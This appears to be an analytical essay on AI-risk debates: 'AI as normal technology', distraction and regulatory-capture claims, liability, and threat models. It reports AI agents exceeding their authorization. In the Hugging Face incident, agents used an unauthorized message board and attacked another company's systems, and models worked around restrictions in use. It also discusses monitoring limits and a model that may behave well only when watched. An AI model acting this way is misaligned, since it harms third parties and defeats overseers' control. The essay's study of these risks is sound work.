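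Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that the whole economy will take decades to reorganize, but an intelligence explosion would need only one industry to adopt AI quickly. They also argue that how fast methods improve isn't directly relevant to AI's impact, because both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. This argument fails if a company can lose control of a model it uses only internally.

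The AI Futures Project also disputes that human ability is near the limit in fields such as forecasting and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasting has improved a great deal since the 1980s, through better selection of forecasters and better ways of combining their estimates, so anyone who had declared a limit then would have been wrong. It adds that human evolution did not reward perfect forecasts.

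The two sides agree about control more than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and restricted access work on systems of roughly human ability, and it wants them in the early years. But it compares relying on them against a hostile superintelligence to relying on a good password against the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. An intelligence agency also has to make sure that its own staff are loyal, because no security rule is enough to stop a traitor inside. The comparison is persuasive if a superintelligence exists and is hostile, but it can't show that either will happen.

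The AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree about speculative risks. The AI Futures Project argues that nuclear war is as speculative as an AI catastrophe, since skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one have differed by a factor of ten. It adds that in early March 2020 people also dismissed the risk of a coronavirus pandemic as resting on unproven assumptions. It takes Narayanan and Kapoor to be telling policymakers to set such risks aside. This is somewhat unfair, because they ask for more research on risks, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which they say would help even if they are wrong about AI.

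They do oppose preparing for superintelligence in particular. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, considers this the more important part of their argument for lawyers. On this view, safety laws aimed at AGI today would solve the wrong problems, as would electricity laws written by people who had just seen their first steam engine. But a law can help without predicting the details of a technology. For example, a law that makes companies report accidents is useful whatever kind of accident comes next.

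*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first and that some of the essay's policies may be right. But it denies that a gradual start would show that AI is continuous with past technologies. The post is right about this, because an intelligence explosion could also look gradual in its first months.

### How the predictions have held up

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson wrote about the dispute in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that he agreed with them about the economy. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate, all of which is consistent with slow diffusion. The patches that AI systems drafted for the Linux kernel give some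 support to the claim that AI helps defenders, although an attacker could have used the same ability to exploit the flaws.

Thompson disagreed with them about safety, and their reply concedes that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion is therefore a reason to expect gradual job losses, but it does not protect against misuse. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability.

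Other predictions have been less accurate. The essay predicted that AI research would be automated gradually, but Anthropic reported a rapid increase over five months of 2026. The essay also predicted that developers would weed out systems that behave badly before anyone relied on them. Anthropic's models passed enough tests to go on sale and still worked around restrictions in ordinary use. The company changed their training but did not take them off the market as the owners of the paperclip robot would have done.

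Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue one objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training effective agents, and the swarm in the Hugging Face incident was both effective and dangerous. The incident weakens their claim but doesn't refute it, because the claim was about a narrower kind of training.

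The essay treated unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents, but Kapoor and Narayanan have themselves noticed agents improving. In May, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had published neither the prompt nor the code. But they accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

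The prediction about persuasion is difficult to test because it covers only acts against a person's own interests. Getting strangers to donate to charity wouldn't count, since people do that voluntarily. This restriction makes the prediction less likely to be proved wrong, but also less reassuring, because an AI system could gain more access by offering an overworked manager something he wants, such as a week's work done in a morning.

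*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up to the essay, describes their worldview as almost a tautology and finds it strange that disappointment with one model, GPT-5, won people over to it. They are right that one model proves little. But a view that is almost true by definition can't be used to predict what will happen in 2027. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) gave a clearer condition, saying that the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He also said that he was not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. With that condition, the forecast depends on the same unsettled question as Good's argument, which is whether AI research will lead to runaway self-improvement.

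### If every failure is a human failure

Some critics go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and infer that nobody needs to study superintelligence at all, because people can prevent a disaster by correcting their own faults. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. Frailty includes ignorance and bias as well as vices such as greed and recklessness, and it can affect the design of a system, its use or its regulation. The argument goes:

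1. AI can pose an existential risk only if some human frailty contributes.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the frailties involved.
3. People have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

Much of this is true. A company that tests a product carelessly needs to test it better, whether the danger is a wrong diagnosis or the end of the world. But the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone has to work out how a disaster might happen before we can know which weaknesses matter, and that may mean studying scenarios we would drop if we accepted the argument.

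Swoboda and colleagues also question the first premise. Several research teams might each publish harmless results that are dangerous in combination, without any team being reckless. A defender can answer that combining the results without enough care was itself a human failing. But if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the premise is true by definition and gives us no information about AI, since it would be equally true of bridges. "Reduce human frailty" then means only "prevent disasters", and people still have to work out how, which includes doing the work on superintelligence that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

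They add that people may be unable to correct their frailties well enough. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, disagree so widely about its risks that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. If the people who know most can be that mistaken, a plan that relies on better human judgment is risky.

### What the account recommends

The institutional account is more useful as a source of remedies than as a reason to ignore superintelligence. The main remedies are familiar from other industries.

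| Remedy | How it would work | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | A company that pays for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it | Someone has to trace the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe |
| Competition law | Many suppliers mean that one flaw does not affect everyone | More companies could build a dangerous system |
| Procurement rules | Public agencies buy only systems that outsiders have tested | They cover only what governments buy |
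| Limits on deployment | A regulator licenses risky uses and can withdraw the license | They miss what a company does with a model internally |
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Regulators and other companies hear of failures early | Somebody has to notice the failure first |

Regulation has ended dangerous races before. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, mines, meatpacking and garment factories, where companies neglected safety until the law made them bear the cost. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Procurement requirements could have helped New York City, whose chatbot was evidently tested too little and told businesses to break the law.

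The two views of AI conflict most over competition. Narayanan and Kapoor favor open models and many regulators, partly to keep power from concentrating, and they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. For now they would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That works only if signs of danger appear early enough, because nobody can recall an open model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

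In their answer to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan say three features make a government measure "extraordinary" and therefore harder to justify: it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making laws. They point out that controlling nuclear weapons has required decades of diplomacy and even military force, although bomb makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material, and rivals can match the leading models within months.

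These tests are useful, and Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models does fairly well on them. It is precautionary, but a legislature would have to pass it, and the company that would have to wait is the one whose research creates the danger. Someone who accepts the whole case for resilience can therefore still support a limit on the speed of AI research. A ban on open models does worse on the tests, because it would restrict many people to stop a few criminals.

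### An organization that cannot correct its own system

Every remedy so far assumes that a responsible organization would know what to do. Suppose a company adopts every remedy in the account, with an independent board, patient investors, outside auditors and full liability for any harm. It trains a model that passes every test but, in use, sometimes takes steps that nobody can explain. The company retrains the model until the steps stop, but its engineers can't tell whether the model has changed its goal or has only learned to avoid those steps when someone is watching.

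The company in this story already wants to fix the problem but lacks a method, so better incentives wouldn't help. Nobody involved is greedy or careless. Anthropic had a small version of this problem in 2026, when it at first misdiagnosed its models' attacks on real systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that deception is an engineering problem. The company can look inside the model, which no employer can do with an employee, and it can use other AI systems to help detect deception. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about models like today's. But engineers may not solve the problem before the next model arrives, and solving it would mean studying the model as an agent with goals.

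A well-governed company would switch off a system it could not correct and accept the loss. Good institutions make this more likely, such as a board that can overrule the chief executive or a law that also binds competitors. But this depends on the engineers recognizing that they can't correct the system, and on the company being able to do without it.

Oversight becomes harder as the gap in ability between overseers and AI grows. A bank inspector can check a bank's accounts because she could have kept them herself. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) asks how far authority can work when the governed are vastly more capable than those who govern them, and it proposes a test with six dimensions. If auditors can't follow what a model is doing, a second team of auditors adds little. The institutional account has no solution to this problem and depends on alignment research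 for one.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resilience. The first maintains the physical and institutional conditions that make it possible to contain an AI system, however capable it becomes. The second limits the harm caused by restricting or shutting down the infrastructure the system runs on. The paper calls such measures highly tractable compared with slowing AI development or solving alignment. The first aim is too ambitious, because a capable enough system might undermine those conditions without anyone noticing. The second, which prepares people to do without the system, requires less. The power company in the earlier example could have kept four operators on the night shift and had them run the network by hand once a month. That would cost money every year and wouldn't change the system's goals, but the company could switch the system off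 the first time it reversed a command, without waiting to find out why.

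## What extinction warnings do to attention and regulation

Some critics say that extinction warnings use up limited attention from regulators and the press that should go to harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and surveillance. Others say that the warnings mainly help the companies whose leaders issue them. Both are claims about the warnings' effects, and neither depends on whether AI could kill everyone.

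### The distraction argument

People who call extinction warnings a distraction seldom explain how the distraction works. Swoboda and colleagues put an argument together from popular sources, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, a blog post by Thorstad and remarks by Gebru:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - Hype and investment in AI increase.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
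   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders write bills about possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

For each effect they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
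| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | There is no evidence of this, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, because money can go to both problems |
| Executives dominate the debate | Partly, but academics, politicians and others speak too | Probably not, since executives have long dominated debates about their industries | It could |
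| Companies talk about future risks | There is limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they also played down present harms |
| Politicians write bills about future AI | Mostly not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Risto Uuk and his co-authors conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, so the paper partly defends his employer's work. Their evidence is public, but some of it is weaker than they suggest.

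For the fourth effect, they point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 and signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. The veto was the outcome of the debate, so it doesn't show how much of the legislature's time the debate took. The deepfake bills are better evidence because they show that lawmakers found time for both issues.

On the third effect, they argue that a company that wanted everyone to talk about future dangers would be unlikely to silence its own staff, and they cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. But a company might silence its staff if it wanted to choose which dangers people heard about and who described them.

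Two of these effects are easier to find now than when they were described. On September 23, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed ambassadors at the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, according to a photo caption in Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Few industries get to brief the Security Council on their own dangers. This does not establish whether the briefing distracted the ambassadors from anything else.

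Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. In a 2023 reply to the extinction statement, Richards and his colleagues argued that attention is finite and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish which topics lose attention. Someone who spends an evening reading about extinction might otherwise have read about biased algorithms, or about something unrelated to AI. She might also become interested in AI and read about biased algorithms the next day. Swoboda and colleagues think such spillovers are common, though they concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from a model's training data may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, so engineers who work on one problem have less time for the other.

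*Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to the *Nature* editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The reply's title suggests the familiar argument that a large enough disaster deserves attention even if it is improbable, but that argument does not settle whether discussing existential risks takes attention away from anything else.

### What five headlines did to readers

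Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

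Participants were in four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI as a catastrophic risk, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between the groups that read them.

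Participants then rated possible outcomes in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. These are the effects of the extinction headlines:

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
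| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by luck, and the adjusted *P* values allow for this. Researchers usually call a result significant if *P* is below 0.05.)

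The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. In Study 1, they also made people think it more capable of causing immediate harm. If the distraction argument were right about ordinary readers, the headlines should have made immediate harms seem less serious.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in Study 2, which just missed significance. Study 3 was larger and did not replicate the drop. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large drop is unlikely but a small one is possible. The unweighted average of the two studies is a drop of about 0.16 points. "No consistent evidence of distraction" is therefore more accurate than the paper's title, and it is close to Hoes and Gilardi's own wording in the text.

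In Study 3, people rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two as about equal, even though existential risks include human extinction. The rating scale stopped at 10, so it may not have captured the difference.

The experiments are good evidence about readers' opinions, but the distraction argument is mostly about limited time, money and news space. Participants could give every risk a 9, whereas a legislature can't debate every bill, a foundation that pays for research on rogue AI has less money for research on bias, and an editor who runs an extinction story has to drop another one. Hoes and Gilardi also showed people the headlines only once and questioned them in the same survey, so the experiments don't show what years of such coverage would do. None of the results concern legislators, funders or editors,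 who decide what the public hears about.

### Coverage, money and laws

For those groups, Swoboda and colleagues rely largely on evidence that Erich Grunewald collected in 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. He looked at laws, Google searches, social media followers and grants.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as larger dangers. The AI Safety Summit in Britain was more one-sided, with three of its four roundtables on risk covering subjects related to existential risk. Searches for most critics and their organizations held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model, more searches about existential risk were associated with fewer about copyright but more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

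The Ford Foundation also kept funding DAIR, Gebru's institute, giving it $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023. But a foundation may spend months on a grant, so it could easily have decided on the 2023 grant before the public mood changed. Grunewald himself considered each piece of evidence weak, and all of it comes from the first months of a debate that has lasted more than three years.

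There is less systematic evidence for later years, but the journalist Kahn (2026) writes in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that until September 2026, when politicians debated AI regulation at all, they talked about data centers, electricity bills, jobs, education, mental health, discrimination and civil liberties. This suggests that the 2023 warnings had not pushed present harms off the agenda, since three years should have been long enough for such an effect to show.

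The agenda then changed within days. On September 9, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His posts got more than 110 million views, according to *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026). Kahn reports that warnings from current and former employees dominated the news worldwide for a week.

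In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) finds the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious because they came just as people of different political views were uniting against data centers and AI in classrooms. She doesn't claim to know what the executives believe, but she argues that talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid known harms, whether or not anyone means it to be.

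OpenAI published its account of the July attack on Hugging Face on August 26, two weeks before Coxon resigned. Kahn thinks that coverage of such episodes, along with people's own experience of AI agents, made the public readier to listen. He says Anthropic's approaching stock market listing also helped.

An easy test of Lennard's claim would be to count the articles that the same newspapers ran on data centers, schools and discrimination in the months before and after that week. A lasting fall would support her, but a one-week dip would not mean much. The few signs so far do not suggest that the public forgot its other complaints. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, wrote that voters in the November midterm elections had dealt Silicon Valley a "crushing blow". This is weak evidence, because Duran is a committed opponent of the industry and voters had many other concerns.

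Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, worries that the press's obsession with doomsday hides a different problem: the regulators who are supposed to protect the public no longer function. If he is right, both sides have a problem, because a regulator that can't deal with a faulty chatbot won't be able to deal with a superintelligence. But the week he complains about also brought regulation back into politics. Kahn describes regulatory efforts that had mostly stalled for years and suddenly became possible again.

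This evidence makes it unlikely that extinction warnings have caused a large and lasting loss of attention to present harms. It is much less informative about their effect on money, and tells us very little about their effect on the many small choices officials and editors make between subjects.

### The industry that warns about itself

In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to ask for more research rather than deny the evidence outright. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) says that other industries copied them, and that even nuclear power companies have always played down the likelihood or scale of a catastrophe. He thinks AI executives have found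 a new strategy, which is to warn of future dangers so extreme that present ones seem small, and to imply that only they can control what they have made.

Kayser-Bril has some good evidence. Elon Musk signed the letter asking for a pause in 2023 and started an AI company the same year. Official documents on AI risk, such as one from the U.S. government in 2016 and one from the European Commission in 2021, did not mention the collapse of society. But when von der Leyen read out the extinction statement in September 2023, she went on to praise the voluntary rules that companies had agreed to in the U.S., and Kayser-Bril says she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act some months later.

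The same speech also called for quick adoption of that act, so it only partly supports his account. The fact that a weaker law followed a warning doesn't prove that the warning weakened it. European companies and governments had other reasons to want fewer rules, such as fear of falling behind the United States and China.

Kayser-Bril also notes that Meta and YouTube still use the tobacco method. In a March 2026 trial over claims that they had designed addictive products, their experts said the evidence was too weak to blame them. Google, which owns YouTube, comes closer than Meta to doubting present harms while warning of future ones, because the head of its AI laboratory signed the extinction statement. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed it.

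Gebru makes a similar charge in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She says that Musk, Altman and Amodei are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent", when they should be discussing how unreliable the systems are. She says they lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, which normally means that companies shape their own regulation to their advantage.

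Her charge combines three claims: warnings might advertise the product, win favorable rules, or replace ordinary liability. Warnings could do any one of these without the other two, and events since 2024 fit some of the claims much better than others.

### Warnings as advertising

The first claim dates back at least to ChatGPT's success. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes Altman's description of superintelligence as perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history, and comments, "The paranoia is the marketing." Stoller adds a financial motive. He argues that the leading AI companies are probably not profitable and face cheaper Chinese competitors, and that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a valuation of several trillion dollars. An investor who hears that a company's product could end civilization may conclude that it could also make a lot of money.

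Some people may well reason this way, but the events of September 2026 are mixed evidence. Lennard admits that AI stocks fell during the week of warnings. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded yet, so the fall reflects only how investors felt about other AI companies. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because of concerns about the safety of the latest models, although Kahn thinks he also hinted that the business wasn't ready. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so the warnings did not scare off its investors.

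Companies have every reason to exaggerate warnings that describe a useful capability, because these are much better advertising than warnings of extinction. "Our model finds security flaws that experts miss" is frightening, but it also gives a bank a reason to buy the model. The bank can't tell from "Our model may one day kill everyone" whether the model can do its accounts.

The companies also did not control what people heard. Stoller writes that executives "engineered" the panic, but his own account centers on Coxon, who had just quit and was telling the public that two of the companies were irresponsible. A company might welcome being called powerful, but it is harder to see why it would want its own researchers to call it reckless shortly before it sold shares.

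### Warnings and favorable rules

California's bill SB 1047 was the first big test of the second claim, that companies warn of extinction to get rules they like. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. If the claim were true, the companies that had warned of extinction should have supported the bill.

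OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, although Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes and, after lawmakers made several of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he objected that it could burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation, and that it overlooked smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous.

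The industry got its way with the usual argument that regulation would be bad for business. Talk of catastrophe had given lawmakers the idea for the bill. Anthropic's role looks most like regulatory capture, because the company warned of great danger but also helped to weaken the bill meant to address it. One of the changes removed most of the state's power to sue a company before its model had done any harm.

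California's next attempt, the transparency law of 2025, fits the claim a little better. It mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it. Leading companies were already publishing such policies, so the law changed little for them. But capture usually works by burdening newcomers, and this law puts its heaviest duties on the biggest companies. It may also have some force, since Kahn notes that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it in September 2026.

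Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026, that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but companies can decline to take part. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order contains the framework of a workable system but fails to make it mandatory. If Gebru's charge is correct, we would expect a voluntary scheme like this one.

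In 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign nationals. Anthropic took both offline, the same week it had released Fable to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls this the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI. Anthropic complained that the directive didn't specify the security concern, and said the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

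The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and customers began regaining access the next day (Stanciuc (2026), *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). A company that had captured its regulator would not have lost its best products for more than two weeks without a clear explanation. Anthropic had itself limited access to Mythos over cybersecurity fears. If officials were acting on the same fears, the company's warnings helped bring about a restriction it opposed.

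The rest of the industry was also unhappy. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes companies that had counted on Trump to leave them alone, some of which now missed the kind of regulation they associated with Biden.

Capture could still happen later. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to avoid normal rulemaking and court review. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. By mid-October the government had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Officials who can block a model without giving reasons can also approve one without giving reasons, so the system that hurt Anthropic in June could just as easily favor whichever company gets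 on best with the White House.

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29 is the clearest evidence for Gebru's argument. It gave the companies voluntary standards after weeks of warnings about human extinction. Companies often neglect rules that nobody enforces. A survey by the accounting firm EY, which Kahn mentions, found that half of companies don't follow even their own AI policies.

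In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) call for legal requirements for the development process itself. The summer's attacks on outside systems took place while companies were developing and testing unreleased models, so a check shortly before release comes too late to prevent such attacks. MacCarthy and Beier point to this gap, which suits the companies. How companies respond to a bill that would close it will be a better test of their motives than anything they have signed so far.

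### A slowdown as an illegal agreement

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini took the charge of self-interest to federal court in California, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying subscribers. They say the companies broke antitrust law on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on slowing down and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him. They argue that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly (Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

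The cartel theory isn't absurd, because each company spends enormous sums to keep up with the others, and all of them could save money by slowing down together. But a cartel normally tries to keep newcomers out, while a slowdown among the leaders would help everyone else catch up. Cartels also tend to meet in private, whereas these companies discussed their plans in public. Amodei had also asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some conversations about safety.

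He did not get it. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Trump rejected the calls for regulation as part of a conspiracy, and asked why company leaders would want rules that he said could bankrupt them. His question is also a problem for the capture claim, because companies asking for rules that would hurt them that badly would not be acting selfishly. If they instead expected to profit from the rules, they had failed to convince the president of that.

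In his answer to Amodei, Altman welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", a phrase that deserves more suspicion than the slowdown does. Such a framework could set a minimum that states may exceed, which would restrain OpenAI. It could instead override stricter state laws, which might benefit OpenAI more than alarming headlines would.

### Warnings in place of liability

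Gebru's third claim is that companies talk about new dangers to avoid liability under existing laws. The journalist David Sirota (2026) agrees that the existing tools would work, and points out that liability laws have limited the risks of earlier technologies. He thinks the real existential risk is that rich companies will use corruption to block similar laws for AI.

So far, extinction warnings have not protected AI companies from ordinary law. Plaintiffs in the antitrust suit used the warnings against them, relying mainly on executives' public statements about slowing down. Courts have held companies responsible for what their chatbots said without needing a theory of superintelligence. The voluntary September accord can't replace any law, and Amodei's proposal would leave companies open to lawsuits, contrary to the claim that extinction warnings shield them.

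SB 1047 is the best evidence that OpenAI and Google may have wanted the public to worry about the danger of AI but wanted someone else to pay for the harm. Their leaders had warned that AI could cause human extinction, but both companies then opposed the California bill, which would have made them liable for catastrophes.

Existing law may also fall short. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new corporate crime for preventable harm caused by AI agents. Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI told them to, and prosecutors usually need a person who intended a crime or was reckless about it. That person may be hard to find among thousands of automated decisions.

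A company that asks for a new law is not necessarily trying to escape the old ones. The text of the new law shows whether it is. A safety audit replaces liability if companies that pass can no longer be sued, but it strengthens liability if victims can still sue and use a failed audit as evidence.

### When a motive counts as evidence

Even if all three claims were true and every company head warned of extinction only for profit, AI could still be dangerous. A fire extinguisher salesman has a motive to say that your house might burn down, but his motive doesn't affect whether the wiring is safe.

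An electrician's motive affects how much his warning should change your estimate of the danger. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that your wiring is dangerous, and he would warn you about dangerous wiring 60 percent of the time. If he would warn you about safe wiring just as often, you learn nothing from his warning, and your estimate should stay at 10 percent. But suppose he warns about safe wiring only 20 percent of the time, because false alarms lose him customers. A warning is then three times as likely if the wiring is dangerous as if it is safe, and it should raise your estimate to 25 percent.

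Altman's warning should not lower anyone's estimate of the danger, even if he has a motive to give it. Such a motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but the warning would be evidence of safety only if sellers warned more often when there was no danger than when there was. Kayser-Bril's history suggests one way this could happen, because the cigarette companies kept quiet about a deadly product. But this would be a bold inference from a few industries, and it would imply that we should worry more about AI if Altman stopped warning us.

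An executive's warning deserves more weight the more it harms him to give it. In September 2026 the warnings led to a lawsuit and angered the president, but Anthropic still sold its shares. The consequences were real but not severe, so the warnings deserve only a little weight.

Motive matters most when outsiders cannot check a company's claims. METR confirmed part of Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development, but much of the evidence is redacted. Anyone who accepts the rest of the claim is relying partly on Anthropic's honesty, and has reason to ask what Anthropic gains if people believe it.

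The motive behind a claim matters very little when people can check the reasoning themselves. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, half a century before OpenAI existed. Thorstad's objections to that argument would be equally strong no matter who had funded them. The evidence from the attack on Hugging Face also does not depend on anyone's marketing, because the victim was another company and METR and Redwood Research investigated it. The attack shows that a developer can lose control of its agents during a test, but not that this would cause human extinction.

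Some of the industry's opponents also believe the warnings. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the subscribers who sued over the slowdown, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies govern its safety. He has his own motive, since an alarming claim helps his case. But he and Amodei want opposite things from the court, and a wish to sell Claude can't explain why they agree about the danger.

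## Catastrophe without a rogue superintelligence

The argument that an intelligence explosion would lead to human extinction assumes that AI will improve very fast and that a system will then turn against people. Either could happen without the other. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) lists three beliefs that are common among people who work on AI safety: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Someone could hold all three and still expect every machine to do exactly what its owner says. Bensinger and colleagues, of MIRI, also expect rapid progress, but they think a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals.

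In 2019 Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, described how AI systems could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his account. He thought a sudden loss of control was unlikely. He expected machine learning to improve whatever people can measure, so a police force might get much better at lowering the number of reported crimes than at preventing crime. Training could also produce "greedy" patterns of behavior that expand their own influence until they dominate a system and it breaks down. Christiano has since become far more worried about speed. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November, he gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He still worries that people will fail to make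 AI do what they mean.

Two other accounts of catastrophe do not involve a rogue AI. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a few people could seize power with AI that obeys them. Kulveit and colleagues describe humans slowly losing influence without anyone plotting it or any AI disobeying.

| | Some AI systems turn against people | AI systems obey |
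| --- | --- | --- |
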